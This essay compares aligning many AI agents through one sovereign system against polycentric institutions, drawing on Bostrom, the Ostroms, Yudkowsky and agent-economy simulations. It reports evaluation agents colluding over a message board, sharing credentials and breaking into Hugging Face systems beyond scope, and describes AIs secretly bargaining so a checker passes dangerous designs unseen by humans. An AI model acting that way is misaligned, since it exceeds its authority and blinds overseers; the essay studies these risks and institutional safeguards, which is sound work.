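# Aligning many AI agents through polycentric institutions or through one sovereign system

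## What would it mean to align many AI agents through shared rules?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend and in their interests. The term usually refers to one system and the people who build or use it. Firms now deploy AI agents, which plan and act through software tools, usually on someone's behalf. These agents have begun to deal with agents that belong to other people. Alignment then becomes a question of whether the agents together produce results that people want, including people who own none of them.

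One broad proposal for aligning many AI agents is to build a single aligned system and give it the final say over all the others. The other is to have several overlapping authorities make and enforce rules for the agents, roughly as courts, regulators, trade bodies and contracts govern firms today. Political scientists call this arrangement polycentric governance.

### An order of coffee

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the Australian government. One firm's buying agent sends another firm's selling agent a record that lists the item as coffee, the delivery date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the record as 18 crates on 3 July.

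Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Each does what its principal wants, so both are aligned in the ordinary sense. The order still goes wrong because nothing defines what the fields mean. The two firms lack an institution, which is a set of rules about who may do what, with some means of monitoring, enforcing and changing them. Reid and colleagues suggest an agreed vocabulary and a clause that settles in advance how to resolve disputes. Without the clause, each firm can insist, with some justification, that its own agent acted correctly.

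That is the easy case, since both firms want the coffee to arrive. Agreeing on a price is harder. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval. In parallel runs, the company secretly gave some participants a weaker model. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. Participants rated deals by either model as equally fair, so most of the people who did worse didn't know it. This was a pilot with volunteers, and one company ran the market and every agent, so it is weak evidence about firms with opposed interests. But it does show that an agent with a weaker model can get a worse price however loyal it is.

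Anthropic added that the policy and legal frameworks for such transactions did not yet exist. Mastercard nonetheless launched a service in June 2026 that lets AI agents complete transactions with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

There is also the matter of everyone else. Suppose two rival coffee suppliers' agents each learn to match the other's price rises. Both suppliers gain and their customers pay. Here the agents do harm by serving their principals well, and a population of such agents is badly aligned even if every member passes its own tests. (Words like "learn" and "collude" are shorthand. Reid and colleagues use them for patterns of behaviour, with no claim that the software has human-like intentions.)

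### The collective action problem in numbers

When agents match prices, they cooperate and outsiders lose. The more common worry is that agents will fail to cooperate and lose out themselves. Economists study this problem with a simple game.

Four agents, each with a different principal, hold 10 tokens apiece. Each can keep its tokens or put them in a common pot. The pot multiplies whatever goes in by 1.6 and splits the result equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. The pot could represent a shared register of fraudulent sellers, which costs each firm something to maintain but is worth more to the group than it costs.

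| Agents contributing all 10 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

An agent that contributes *c* tokens, when the four together contribute *C*, ends with 10 − *c* + 0.4*C*. Each token it contributes returns 0.4 tokens to the agent and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four contribute their 10 tokens, each ends with 16. If none do, each keeps its 10. A lone free-rider, which benefits from the others' cooperation without contributing, ends with 22 while the other three get 12. However many others contribute, a contributor that stops contributing gains 6 tokens.

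This is a collective action problem because each party gains by not cooperating, although all would gain if all cooperated. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models playing the game, explains that the problem arises when the multiplier is above 1 but below the number of players. The group would gain nothing by filling the pot if the multiplier were 1 or less, and a selfish agent in a group of four would lose nothing by contributing if it were 4 or more.

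People cooperate somewhat more than the arithmetic predicts, at least at first. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes the standard laboratory version, which has ten rounds, 20 tokens per round and the same return of 0.4 per token. Human players start by contributing about half their tokens, then gradually contribute less, though they don't quite reach full free-riding. When experimenters let players pay to penalise one another after each round, cooperation rises.

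A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule. In the table above, fining any agent that keeps all its tokens a little more than 6 would make contributing the better choice in every row. But someone has to notice the free-rider and collect the fine, and someone has to stop the collector from fining agents that did nothing wrong. Advocates of a single authority would give the whole job to one body, while advocates of polycentric governance would split it among several bodies that can check one another.

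Software agents can run into the same problem. Reid and colleagues describe a firm whose agents share a daily allowance of credits for a paid online service. Each agent uses credits whenever doing so helps its own task. The credits run out well before the daily reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used few credits.

### One agency at the top, or many

The most general form of the single-authority idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly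 superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom holds that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is the main argument in their favour. The main argument against them is that a bad one would bring down the whole civilisation.

Polycentric governance comes from a more local dispute, over how to govern American metropolitan areas. Around 1960, reformers argued that the typical metropolitan area, with its overlapping counties, cities, special districts and state agencies, had too many governments and not enough government. They proposed one large unit of government for the whole area, nicknamed "Gargantua". The argument for it had the same structure as the token game. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalls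 the prevailing view that self-seeking citizens and officials would never supply enough of a public good such as security unless a hierarchical government compelled them.

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that the patchwork might be working as a system. Elinor Ostrom quotes their definition of "polycentric" as "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Whether the centres actually act independently has to be checked in each case. They may take each other into account when they compete, sign contracts and run joint projects, or use central mechanisms to resolve their conflicts. To the extent that they do, their behaviour can become coherent and predictable, and they can fairly be called a system.

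Central mechanisms are thus part of the original definition. In their notes, Ostrom and colleagues also granted that competition and collaboration among governments can do damage and may require some central decision-making for the whole area. They thought the concept applied well beyond cities, even to the regional administration of international affairs.

The 1961 article mostly left out law. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) conceded that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected a point made by Michael Polanyi, who had coined the term as far as Ostrom knew. Polanyi's point was that the independent parts of a polycentric order adjust to one another *within a general system of rules*. Later scholars kept the requirement of shared rules. Aligica and Tarko, in an article also titled *Polycentricity*, define polycentricity as many decision centres with limited and autonomous powers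 under an overarching set of rules. A crowd of AI agents with no rules in common is therefore not an example of polycentric governance.

### Who has the last word?

The singleton and the polycentric system overlap more than their names suggest. A singleton, Bostrom writes, "need not be monolithic". It could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If it were a superintelligent machine, it might stay almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security.

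A singleton might have no governing body. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents accept the code and can monitor one another well enough, the remaining agents find it in their own interest to join. If the code then spreads to everyone and is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide, it counts as a singleton. Yet many advocates of polycentric governance hope for something very similar, in which peers enforce rules on one another without a central authority. Vincent Ostrom also allowed that a mostly polycentric system can contain monocentric elements, and that a mostly monocentric system can contain polycentric ones.

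Vincent Ostrom's 1972 paper offers a better dividing line than the number of agents or the amount of freedom they have, since neither determines whether a system is sovereign or polycentric. In a monocentric system, one office or decision structure has the ultimate monopoly on legitimate force. In a polycentric system, no office has that monopoly, and those who rule are themselves subject to law. For AI agents, the corresponding test is whether any one body has final authority that no other can check. If one does, the system is sovereign, whether that body is an AI or an authority acting through AI. If none does, and several bodies govern under some common rules, the system is polycentric.

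The test reclassifies some of Bostrom's examples. A superintelligence that could overrule any market or court is sovereign, even if it leaves them alone. The universal moral code is polycentric, provided that nobody can suspend or rewrite it for everyone else. A democratic world republic would be sovereign if one assembly could override every court and province. With a federal constitution and separated powers, it would probably be polycentric, since that is how Vincent Ostrom classed the design that Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended for the United States.

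The answer can also change with the domain. The owner of an online marketplace may have the final say over who trades there and still lose in court. Legally independent institutions are also not always independent in practice. If three regulators all rely on one company's software to see what agents are doing, they have much less power to check that company than their statutes imply.

### Three tiers of common governance

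Most decisions about AI agents today arise far below the level of world order. Reid and colleagues sort these decisions into three tiers, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents, and the coffee order can pass through all three.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent. If the buyer and the supplier were two departments of the same company, the company could decide what "quantity" means, read both agents' logs and switch either one off. It would trust the agents because it knows where they came from.

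Under **federated governance**, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The buyer and the supplier are now separate firms, and neither can inspect the other's agent. They rely on a contract that covers obligations, liability and disputes, and on common infrastructure such as message formats and identity checks. The participants may write the rules together, or a platform may set them as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues compare this tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because an international framework connects the two countries' regulators and air traffic control systems.

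**Open environments** have no common authority. When the buyer's agent finds a supplier on the internet, it may be unable to tell whom the other agent works for, or whether it is dealing with an AI at all. It therefore makes sense for a firm to distrust unknown agents at first. The firm can restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal mainly with others that have done the same, using shared identity registries and reputation systems. Reid and colleagues judged this infrastructure largely immature as of August 2026.

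A firm's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are, and a firm can change tiers by accident. A company that builds a service agent to talk to human customers leaves the first tier when a customer sends an agent instead.

Reid and colleagues use "polycentric" only for the open tier, which can mislead. By the older definition, the federated tier can be polycentric too, for instance when firms write their rules jointly and can take a dispute to an outside court. It can also be nearly the opposite of polycentric, if a platform's owner writes every rule and hears every appeal. The tiers measure how much governance the agents have in common, not whether anyone can check the governor.

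A company usually does well to keep unified control of its own agents, but this first-tier case doesn't show that the world's agents need one controller too. Courts can reverse a company's decisions and customers can leave, whereas a singleton, by definition, can put down any challenge to its supremacy. Nor does an agreement that works among a dozen firms in a marketplace show that a similar one would work among states. The firms may keep to their agreement partly because a national court will enforce it, and no court with comparable power enforces agreements among states.

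## Why might one sovereign system be safer?

The case for a single authority starts from the lack of a court above states. If a state decides that its survival depends on breaking a treaty, no higher authority can stop it. Bostrom thinks that certain problems may be unsolvable while the world has many independent agencies at its top level, and he lists four that could matter a great deal for humanity's future.

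### Four problems for a world without a top authority

In an arms race, a state that stops building weapons on its own makes itself easier to attack, so every state keeps building even if all would prefer that none did. The Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and they could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by scrapping most of their weapons, as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. An authority that could inspect every arsenal and overpower any state that cheated would make it safe to disarm.

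Races for resources have the same structure, even without the fear of attack. Bostrom's example is a future race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. The economist Robin Hanson built a model that predicts this outcome unless a singleton prevents it. Colonists who conserve resources fall behind those who don't, and if only some colonists agree to conserve, they leave more for those who haven't agreed.

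Extreme inequality could result if one state, elite or person obtained superintelligence first and used it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom argues that a singleton set up beforehand could share the gains more fairly. This argument is the least convincing of the four, because the first to obtain superintelligence might well become a singleton too. It supports settling the terms early more than it supports having one ruler.

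The last problem is evolution, because competition rewards whatever spreads and Bostrom sees no firm reason to suppose that this will be good. A single competitor that tried to hold itself to a higher standard might disappear, but a singleton could change what competition rewards across the whole population.

### If anyone could build the bomb

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds a more urgent reason. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

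Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have closed the physics departments, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the method, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Eventually hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

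The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
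- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world GDP that lasts over a decade.

The easy bomb is dangerous because a few people want to use it, but with other black balls, ordinary actors would have reasons to do the damage. If weapons technology guaranteed that whoever struck first would survive, even peaceful governments would have a reason to strike. If global warming were several times worse than it is, billions of people could wreck civilisation by driving cars and heating homes. Bostrom also allows for accidents that would happen even in a perfectly coordinated world.

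He finds gentler remedies too weak. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%, because a few such people could be enough. A general remedy would require policing that catches nearly every attempt in advance and global governance that can compel states to cooperate, and the world has neither. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI sorts the footage and officials review anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Governments could not safely wait for a threat to appear before building such a system, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead.

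Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not say whether the world should create these powers. The governance he describes would only have to prevent the very worst outcomes, and could leave schools, taxes and most trade alone. Within that area, though, it must be able to force any nation to comply, so it would count as a sovereign system. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

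### The arithmetic of the weakest link

The easy bomb is a weakest-link problem, because one failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that any one of 100 independent actors can cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the total risk is about 63%. A single system with a 10% chance of failure looks much better, even though it is ten times more likely to fail than any one of the 100. To match it, each of the 100 would have to reduce its risk to about 0.1%.

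Now suppose that one failure isn't enough. Perhaps the others can contain a lone rogue, and catastrophe requires several actors to fail together.

| Failures needed, out of 100 actors | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 51 | less than 1 in 10⁷³ |

The 100 actors are safer than the single system when harm requires at least three of them to fail. If harm requires a majority to fail, they are far safer, even when each actor is as unreliable as the single system. For example, if each has a 10% chance of failing, the risk of harm is below 1 in 10²⁴.

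The total risk also depends on the number of actors. Ten actors with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of just under 10%, even if a single failure would be catastrophic. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post about superintelligent systems that obey their human controllers, similarly concludes, without this calculation, that people could probably survive a handful of such systems run by a few governments.

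*The Polarity Problem* considers how having many AIs could be safer than having one. Suppose each new AI has only a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant AI would then probably be a disaster, while among 20 independent AIs there is an 88% chance that at least one is aligned. That helps if one aligned AI can protect people from the other 19. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives a reason to doubt that it can. An AI guarding someone's home can't just wait for an attack, because a hostile AI could cut off the power or destroy its processor with a laser. To guard the home reliably, it would have to watch and control a large part of the world, which would make it close to a sovereign itself.

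These sums assume that the actors fail independently. But agents running on the same model may share its errors, and people who face the same temptation may give in together. Bostrom imagines an action that saves money for each person who takes it, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does so. He thinks it plausible that a saving of less than 1% of a person's income would tempt half of humanity, though by the table's reasoning so many people would never take the action.

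### Would the AIs combine against people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks competing AIs would make a deal with one another rather than keep each other in check, as advocates of having many AIs hope. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and expects the 20 to cooperate with one another but not with people.

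His reason is that AIs could verify promises that people can't. Suppose people use one AI to check another's designs for microscopic machines. The designing AI could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. The checker can rely on this commitment if it can reason about the designing AI's code well enough to confirm it. The people who set up the check can't read the code that well, so they can't join the bargain or notice it.

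*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this argument to property and courts. AIs might cooperate without human law by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves to be easier to trust, or jointly building a successor that represents them all. They could respect each other's property and still take everything that belongs to people. Taking from people need not make AIs distrust each other, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer robs the neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human-made law over superintelligences to a city whose laws let mice make all the important decisions, but where humans would soon be in charge.

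The main question is how well AIs can collude. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) observes that the American constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. But the essay also points out that weaker parties sometimes do quite well. For example, cats take no part in human negotiations, yet they have trained people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care.

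A recent incident offers some evidence that one system might be safer. AI agents in separate evaluation exercises set up a message board, shared credentials and methods of attack, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) quotes from the published reports, in which one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the task, even though it was outside the intended scope. Another judged the attack "clearly unethical" and declined. Ordinary text was enough to organise many of the agents, so they needed no special insight into each other's code. The refusal is a small point in favour of having many agents, though it did not stop the attack.

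Yudkowsky argues that a balance of power among superintelligences would leave people out. A single superintelligence with the wrong goals would do the same, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should build a sovereign.

### Does competition weed out restraint?

Selection can favor AIs that give less to people, even if the AIs never conspire. Suppose two kinds of AI-run firm are equally productive. One kind gives half its output to people and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything and so grows twice as fast. If the second kind starts as 1% of the population, it outnumbers the first after seven rounds of growth. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which AIs copy themselves until they reach the limit of available energy and then undergo strong evolutionary selection.

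A singleton could stop this by making every firm contribute. Chassang, an economist at Princeton, used a simulated farming economy to test whether firms could stop it themselves by refusing to deal with selfish ones. Half of the 100 farms grow barley and half grow hops, and making beer takes both. An AI agent runs each farm according to a "constitution", a short list of written principles.

In each round, an agent plants a crop and meets a random partner. It reads the partner's constitution and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer, and each agent divides its share between people and the expansion of its farm. Forty farms then die, and the farms that invested most in expansion are the likeliest to take over the vacant places. Finally the agents revise their constitutions in the light of experience, and each farm has a one-in-four chance that the model will rewrite one of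 its principles from scratch. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. Chassang ran 100 rounds ten times for each of four starting constitutions:

- *Altruists* return at least half their beer to people and trade with anyone.
- *Enforcers* also refuse partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- *Norm enforcers* also refuse partners that aren't themselves selective in this way.
- *Pragmatic norm enforcers* share less and relax their trading rules when others share little.

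| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Units of beer sent to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement helped, but norm enforcers turned down so many trades that they produced much less beer, and people got hardly more from them than from ordinary enforcers. Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, populations that started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers sent people only about 6% of their beer. In most agents, advice about seeds and growth gradually crowded out their principles, though they never renounced them outright.

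Chassang's mathematics explains the pattern. Ordinary enforcement breaks down because no agent checks whether its partners enforce the rule. An agent that stops enforcing it loses nothing and may gain some trades, and once enough agents have stopped, selfishness becomes advantageous. Norm enforcement prevents this by shutting out any agent that weakens the rule, so it can repel a few selfish newcomers in a very large population.

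Norm enforcement does worse in a small population where selfish agents keep appearing. Let *u* be the selfish fraction of the population and *s* the share of beer that norm enforcers give away. Each kind trades only with its own, so the growth rate per agent is proportional to *u* for selfish agents and to (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) for norm enforcers. If *s* is one half, these rates are equal when *u* is one third, so selfish agents take over once they pass a third of the population, while norm enforcers need more than two thirds. Random changes are therefore far more likely to tip the population into selfishness than out of it. With ten agents and rare mutations, norm enforcers prevail about 0.2% of the time in the long run, and this figure shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

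Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid this problem by acting selfishly until they are a large majority. If they wait for a majority of at least two thirds before giving anything away, they prevail at least half the time.

These results give advocates of a singleton some support, since the best set of peer rules slowed the decline without stopping it. But the rules also more than doubled the share that people received, and the study had no central authority to compare them with. Chassang set high rates of death and mutation to speed up the simulation, so 100 rounds don't correspond to any particular number of years. He also assumed that agents can read one another's constitutions and that production stays decentralised. If a few agents came to control most production, the others could no longer discipline them by refusing to trade, which is the mechanism that did some good here.

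### A ruler without rivals

Bostrom himself raises the main objection, which is that the protections against a bad state today would not work against a bad singleton. When a state adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run countries may inspire reform. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself as insurance, but it would be free to stop. With good enough surveillance and mind control, either kind of singleton might last forever.

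Advanced AI makes this worse because it could end rulers' dependence on other people to work, fight and administer for them. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of research directions posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that this could happen even if AI always does what its operators want. The resulting states could answer to none of their citizens and be more stable and totalitarian than any before. Power today is unequal but fairly spread out by comparison. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

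Creating a singleton is also dangerous. Bostrom warns that if one nation tried to do it by force, others with powerful weapons might fight back, though he adds that trying to prevent a singleton could also do harm. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company automates AI research in 2029 and Chinese rivals follow within months. Fearing that China will pull ahead, the US government merges all American AI development into a single project, so the arms race that a singleton is supposed to end leads the government to concentrate power.

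People who seize power with AI may also fail to keep it. *AI-enabled coups* analyzes how a small group could take over a country. In the discussion of that paper, one commenter points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to control those systems at the same time. A misaligned AI could then very easily take power for itself, so an attempted human takeover makes an AI takeover more likely.

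Yudkowsky distinguishes between an AI that accepts correction and a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so people could safely leave it without an off switch. He considers the Sovereign far out of reach for a first attempt, because human values are too complicated to teach without trial and error, and he thinks the correctable kind is a little less hopeless. His argument undermines the weakest-link example, which assumed without argument that the single system had a 10% chance of failure. If the true figure is above 63%, the single system is more dangerous than the 100 actors, even when any one of them can cause the catastrophe.

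### Who wants a single sovereign now?

None of these writers recommends building a sovereign AI with today's methods. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not to emerge, but he was making a forecast rather than recommending one. Yudkowsky expects that a world of many superintelligences would exclude people, but he also rejects building a Sovereign as a first attempt.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo comes closer to a defence of central control. As Rodriguez summarises his view, a handful of superintelligent systems will effectively control everything, including the armies and the information people see. He wants international agreements on AI development, enforced with hardware checks. His plan would put great power in a few systems, but a democratic process would choose their values. He gives humanity a 25–30% chance of achieving this.

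Much of the current argument is about smaller steps towards centralisation. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). It finds the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to letting a few private companies decide who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

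Millidge doubts that a single AI will come to dominate, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and no leading developer is far ahead of the others. If that is right, no developer will get a sovereign system simply by outpacing its rivals, and anyone who wants one will have to create it by agreement or by force.

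## How are rules among many agents supposed to produce safety?

Advocates of rules among many agents hope to limit the damage an untrustworthy agent can do, since they don't expect anyone to build an AI that people could trust with everything. Banks protect themselves from dishonest clerks in a similar way, by not letting the same clerk both approve a payment and audit it. The proposals differ over who would write the rules, and not all of them are polycentric.

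### From software markets to a patchwork

The computer scientists Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed an early version of this idea in 1988, calling it "agoric" computing after the Greek marketplace. Programs would own resources such as processor time and storage, and sell them to one another. The price of processor time would reflect demand from other programs, so no central scheduler would have to track what each program needed. Programs also could not take anything from each other's memory, a restriction that served the same purpose as property rights among people.

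Drexler returned to the theme in 2019 with Comprehensive AI Services, a model of advanced AI. On this model, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*, arguing that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself.

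The paper's example is a financial report that no single agent could produce alone. One agent takes the job and divides it among three others. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and the fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes up the result. If enough groups like this form, across enough kinds of work, the network as a whole could do whatever a person can.

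Cost is a major reason to expect this. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper specialist models and software that sends each task to the right one. A patchwork might also be hard to notice, because no developer would have trained it as a whole and no test of a single agent would reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, in many fields at once.

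The hypothesis describes a scenario, and one argument for it has weakened. The paper noted that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours, but the best models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. The more one model can do, the less it needs a patchwork around it. The cost argument still holds, however, and several generally intelligent systems that dealt with one another would also need rules.

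Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market where agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. In the market layer, every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before accepting a risky task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. Agents would also pay for the harm they do to shared resources. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding text to a common database if 95% of the text duplicated existing entries, because such clutter makes everyone's searches costlier and less accurate. Safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, because the cost of their checks would otherwise put them at a disadvantage against careless ones.

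The polycentric part lies mostly outside the market. Licensed private auditors and insurers would compete to certify agents, several independent bodies could investigate and intervene, and the law might hold a group of agents liable as it does a company. The authors expect no single layer to be enough, and they consider the layers robust together only if they mostly fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses one harmful act in ten, one in 10,000 gets past all of them when they fail independently, but one in ten does when they all miss the same acts.

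### An economy built for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. People may build an agent economy on purpose, or it may grow by accident. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the agent economy affect the ordinary one, and vice versa.

The authors think the world is heading for an accidental and highly permeable economy, in which AI agents shop, trade and book hotels with ordinary money. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. A similar crash among AI agents could affect firms and households that never used an agent.

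A special currency for agents, with limits on changing it into ordinary money, would make the economy less permeable. But no single firm can control permeability, because agents can trade elsewhere if one marketplace requires the special currency. Firms would therefore have to solve a collective action problem to create the institution that might help them solve others. The paper acknowledges this difficulty but does not resolve it. It recommends starting with supervised pilots, such as a campus energy grid or the water supply of one farming district.

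In the market, every user's agent might start with the same amount of currency. Suppose two agents want the same holiday flat. The agent whose user cares more bids higher, and the other gives way and receives compensation, which it can spend on something that matters more to its own user. Under a fairness test the paper borrows from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own after the auction. The paper acknowledges that equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding. In Anthropic's market, weaker models got worse prices for the same goods. The auction would also ignore people who have no agent.

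The same machinery could serve a public goal in a "mission economy". Public bodies would first choose a goal, such as reducing plastic pollution, through a democratic process, and agents would then earn currency for progress on it. Automated overseers would watch transactions as they happen, automated adjudicators could freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The experts would see only what the automated systems passed to them, so their authority would depend on how well those systems filtered.

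### The governance graph, step by step

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a design a programmer could build. Its governance graph is a public map of the statuses an agent can have, what the agent may do in each, and what moves it from one to another.

The process starts with a written rule. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a grammar for institutions in 1995, and the graph's rulebook, which Pierucci and colleagues call the manifest, follows it. A rule against price-fixing by coffee suppliers' agents might have these parts:

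- *Who:* any agent that sells coffee on this marketplace
- *Must, may or must not:* must not
- *Action:* agree on prices with a rival's agent
- *Condition:* while both are trading here
- *Or else:* the agent moves from Active to Warning

The last part, the "or else", matters most because it turns a norm into a rule. An agent follows a norm if it happens to be disposed to. Pierucci and colleagues class today's alignment training as a norm, since training may teach a model not to deceive but attaches no formal penalty if it later does.

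Each agent then has a standing. The most detailed of three versions has four standings, each with its own list of permitted actions. An Active agent trades freely, an agent under Warning faces closer monitoring and minor restrictions, a Fined agent loses some of its earnings, and a Suspended agent loses many of its permissions.

A program called the Oracle monitors the agents by comparing their recorded actions and messages with the manifest. When it finds a violation, a second program, the Controller, moves the agent to a stricter standing and applies the sanction. Every move goes into a log that auditors can inspect. A warned agent can regain its standing by joining a compliance programme, a fined one by earning credit through helpful behaviour, and a suspended one by going through a formal procedure. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the gain, as the fine of a little over 6 tokens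 does in the pot game.

The simplest version has two standings, Active and Suspended, and needs about three settings, but it punishes a single odd price as harshly as a cartel. The version with four standings can distinguish between the two offenses but needs at least eighteen settings.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that the graph makes large populations much easier to check. To verify 100 agents from the inside, someone would have to examine each agent and then all 4,950 pairs, because two agents harmless alone can be harmful together. The graph stays the same size however many agents it governs, so someone could check it once and then only track each agent's standing.

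This comparison makes the graph look better than it is. The accompanying proof shows that no agent gains by breaking a rule alone, but the members of a cartel break rules together, and their combined gains may outweigh the penalty. The Oracle must also recognise whatever forms of collusion agents invent, and checking the rulebook once cannot guarantee that it will. The same group has tested the design on simulated price-fixing.

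The design also leaves open who should own the graph. A marketplace could run one under a court's supervision, or a company could run one without being accountable to anyone, which would make the graph a tool of a sovereign system.

### Alignment as a constitutional problem

Séb Krier, an AI governance specialist who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, states the general idea in a 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute. If developers split work among many agents and set strict rules for how the agents communicate, he writes, alignment becomes "a constitutional problem of institutional design" rather than mainly a question about a model's inner character.

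A company prefers honest employees, but it also separates departments and audits the accounts. Krier would treat agents the same way, and uses the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. The agents gained from stealing information about their test because the system rewarded a right answer however they got it. A separate checker could have accepted an answer only if the record showed that the agent had reached it by the intended route. To recruit an accomplice, an agent might have to get its message past a randomly chosen critic. Krier also notes that authorities already break up cartels by letting off the member who reports the others. A firm can tighten rules like these much faster than it can retrain a model.

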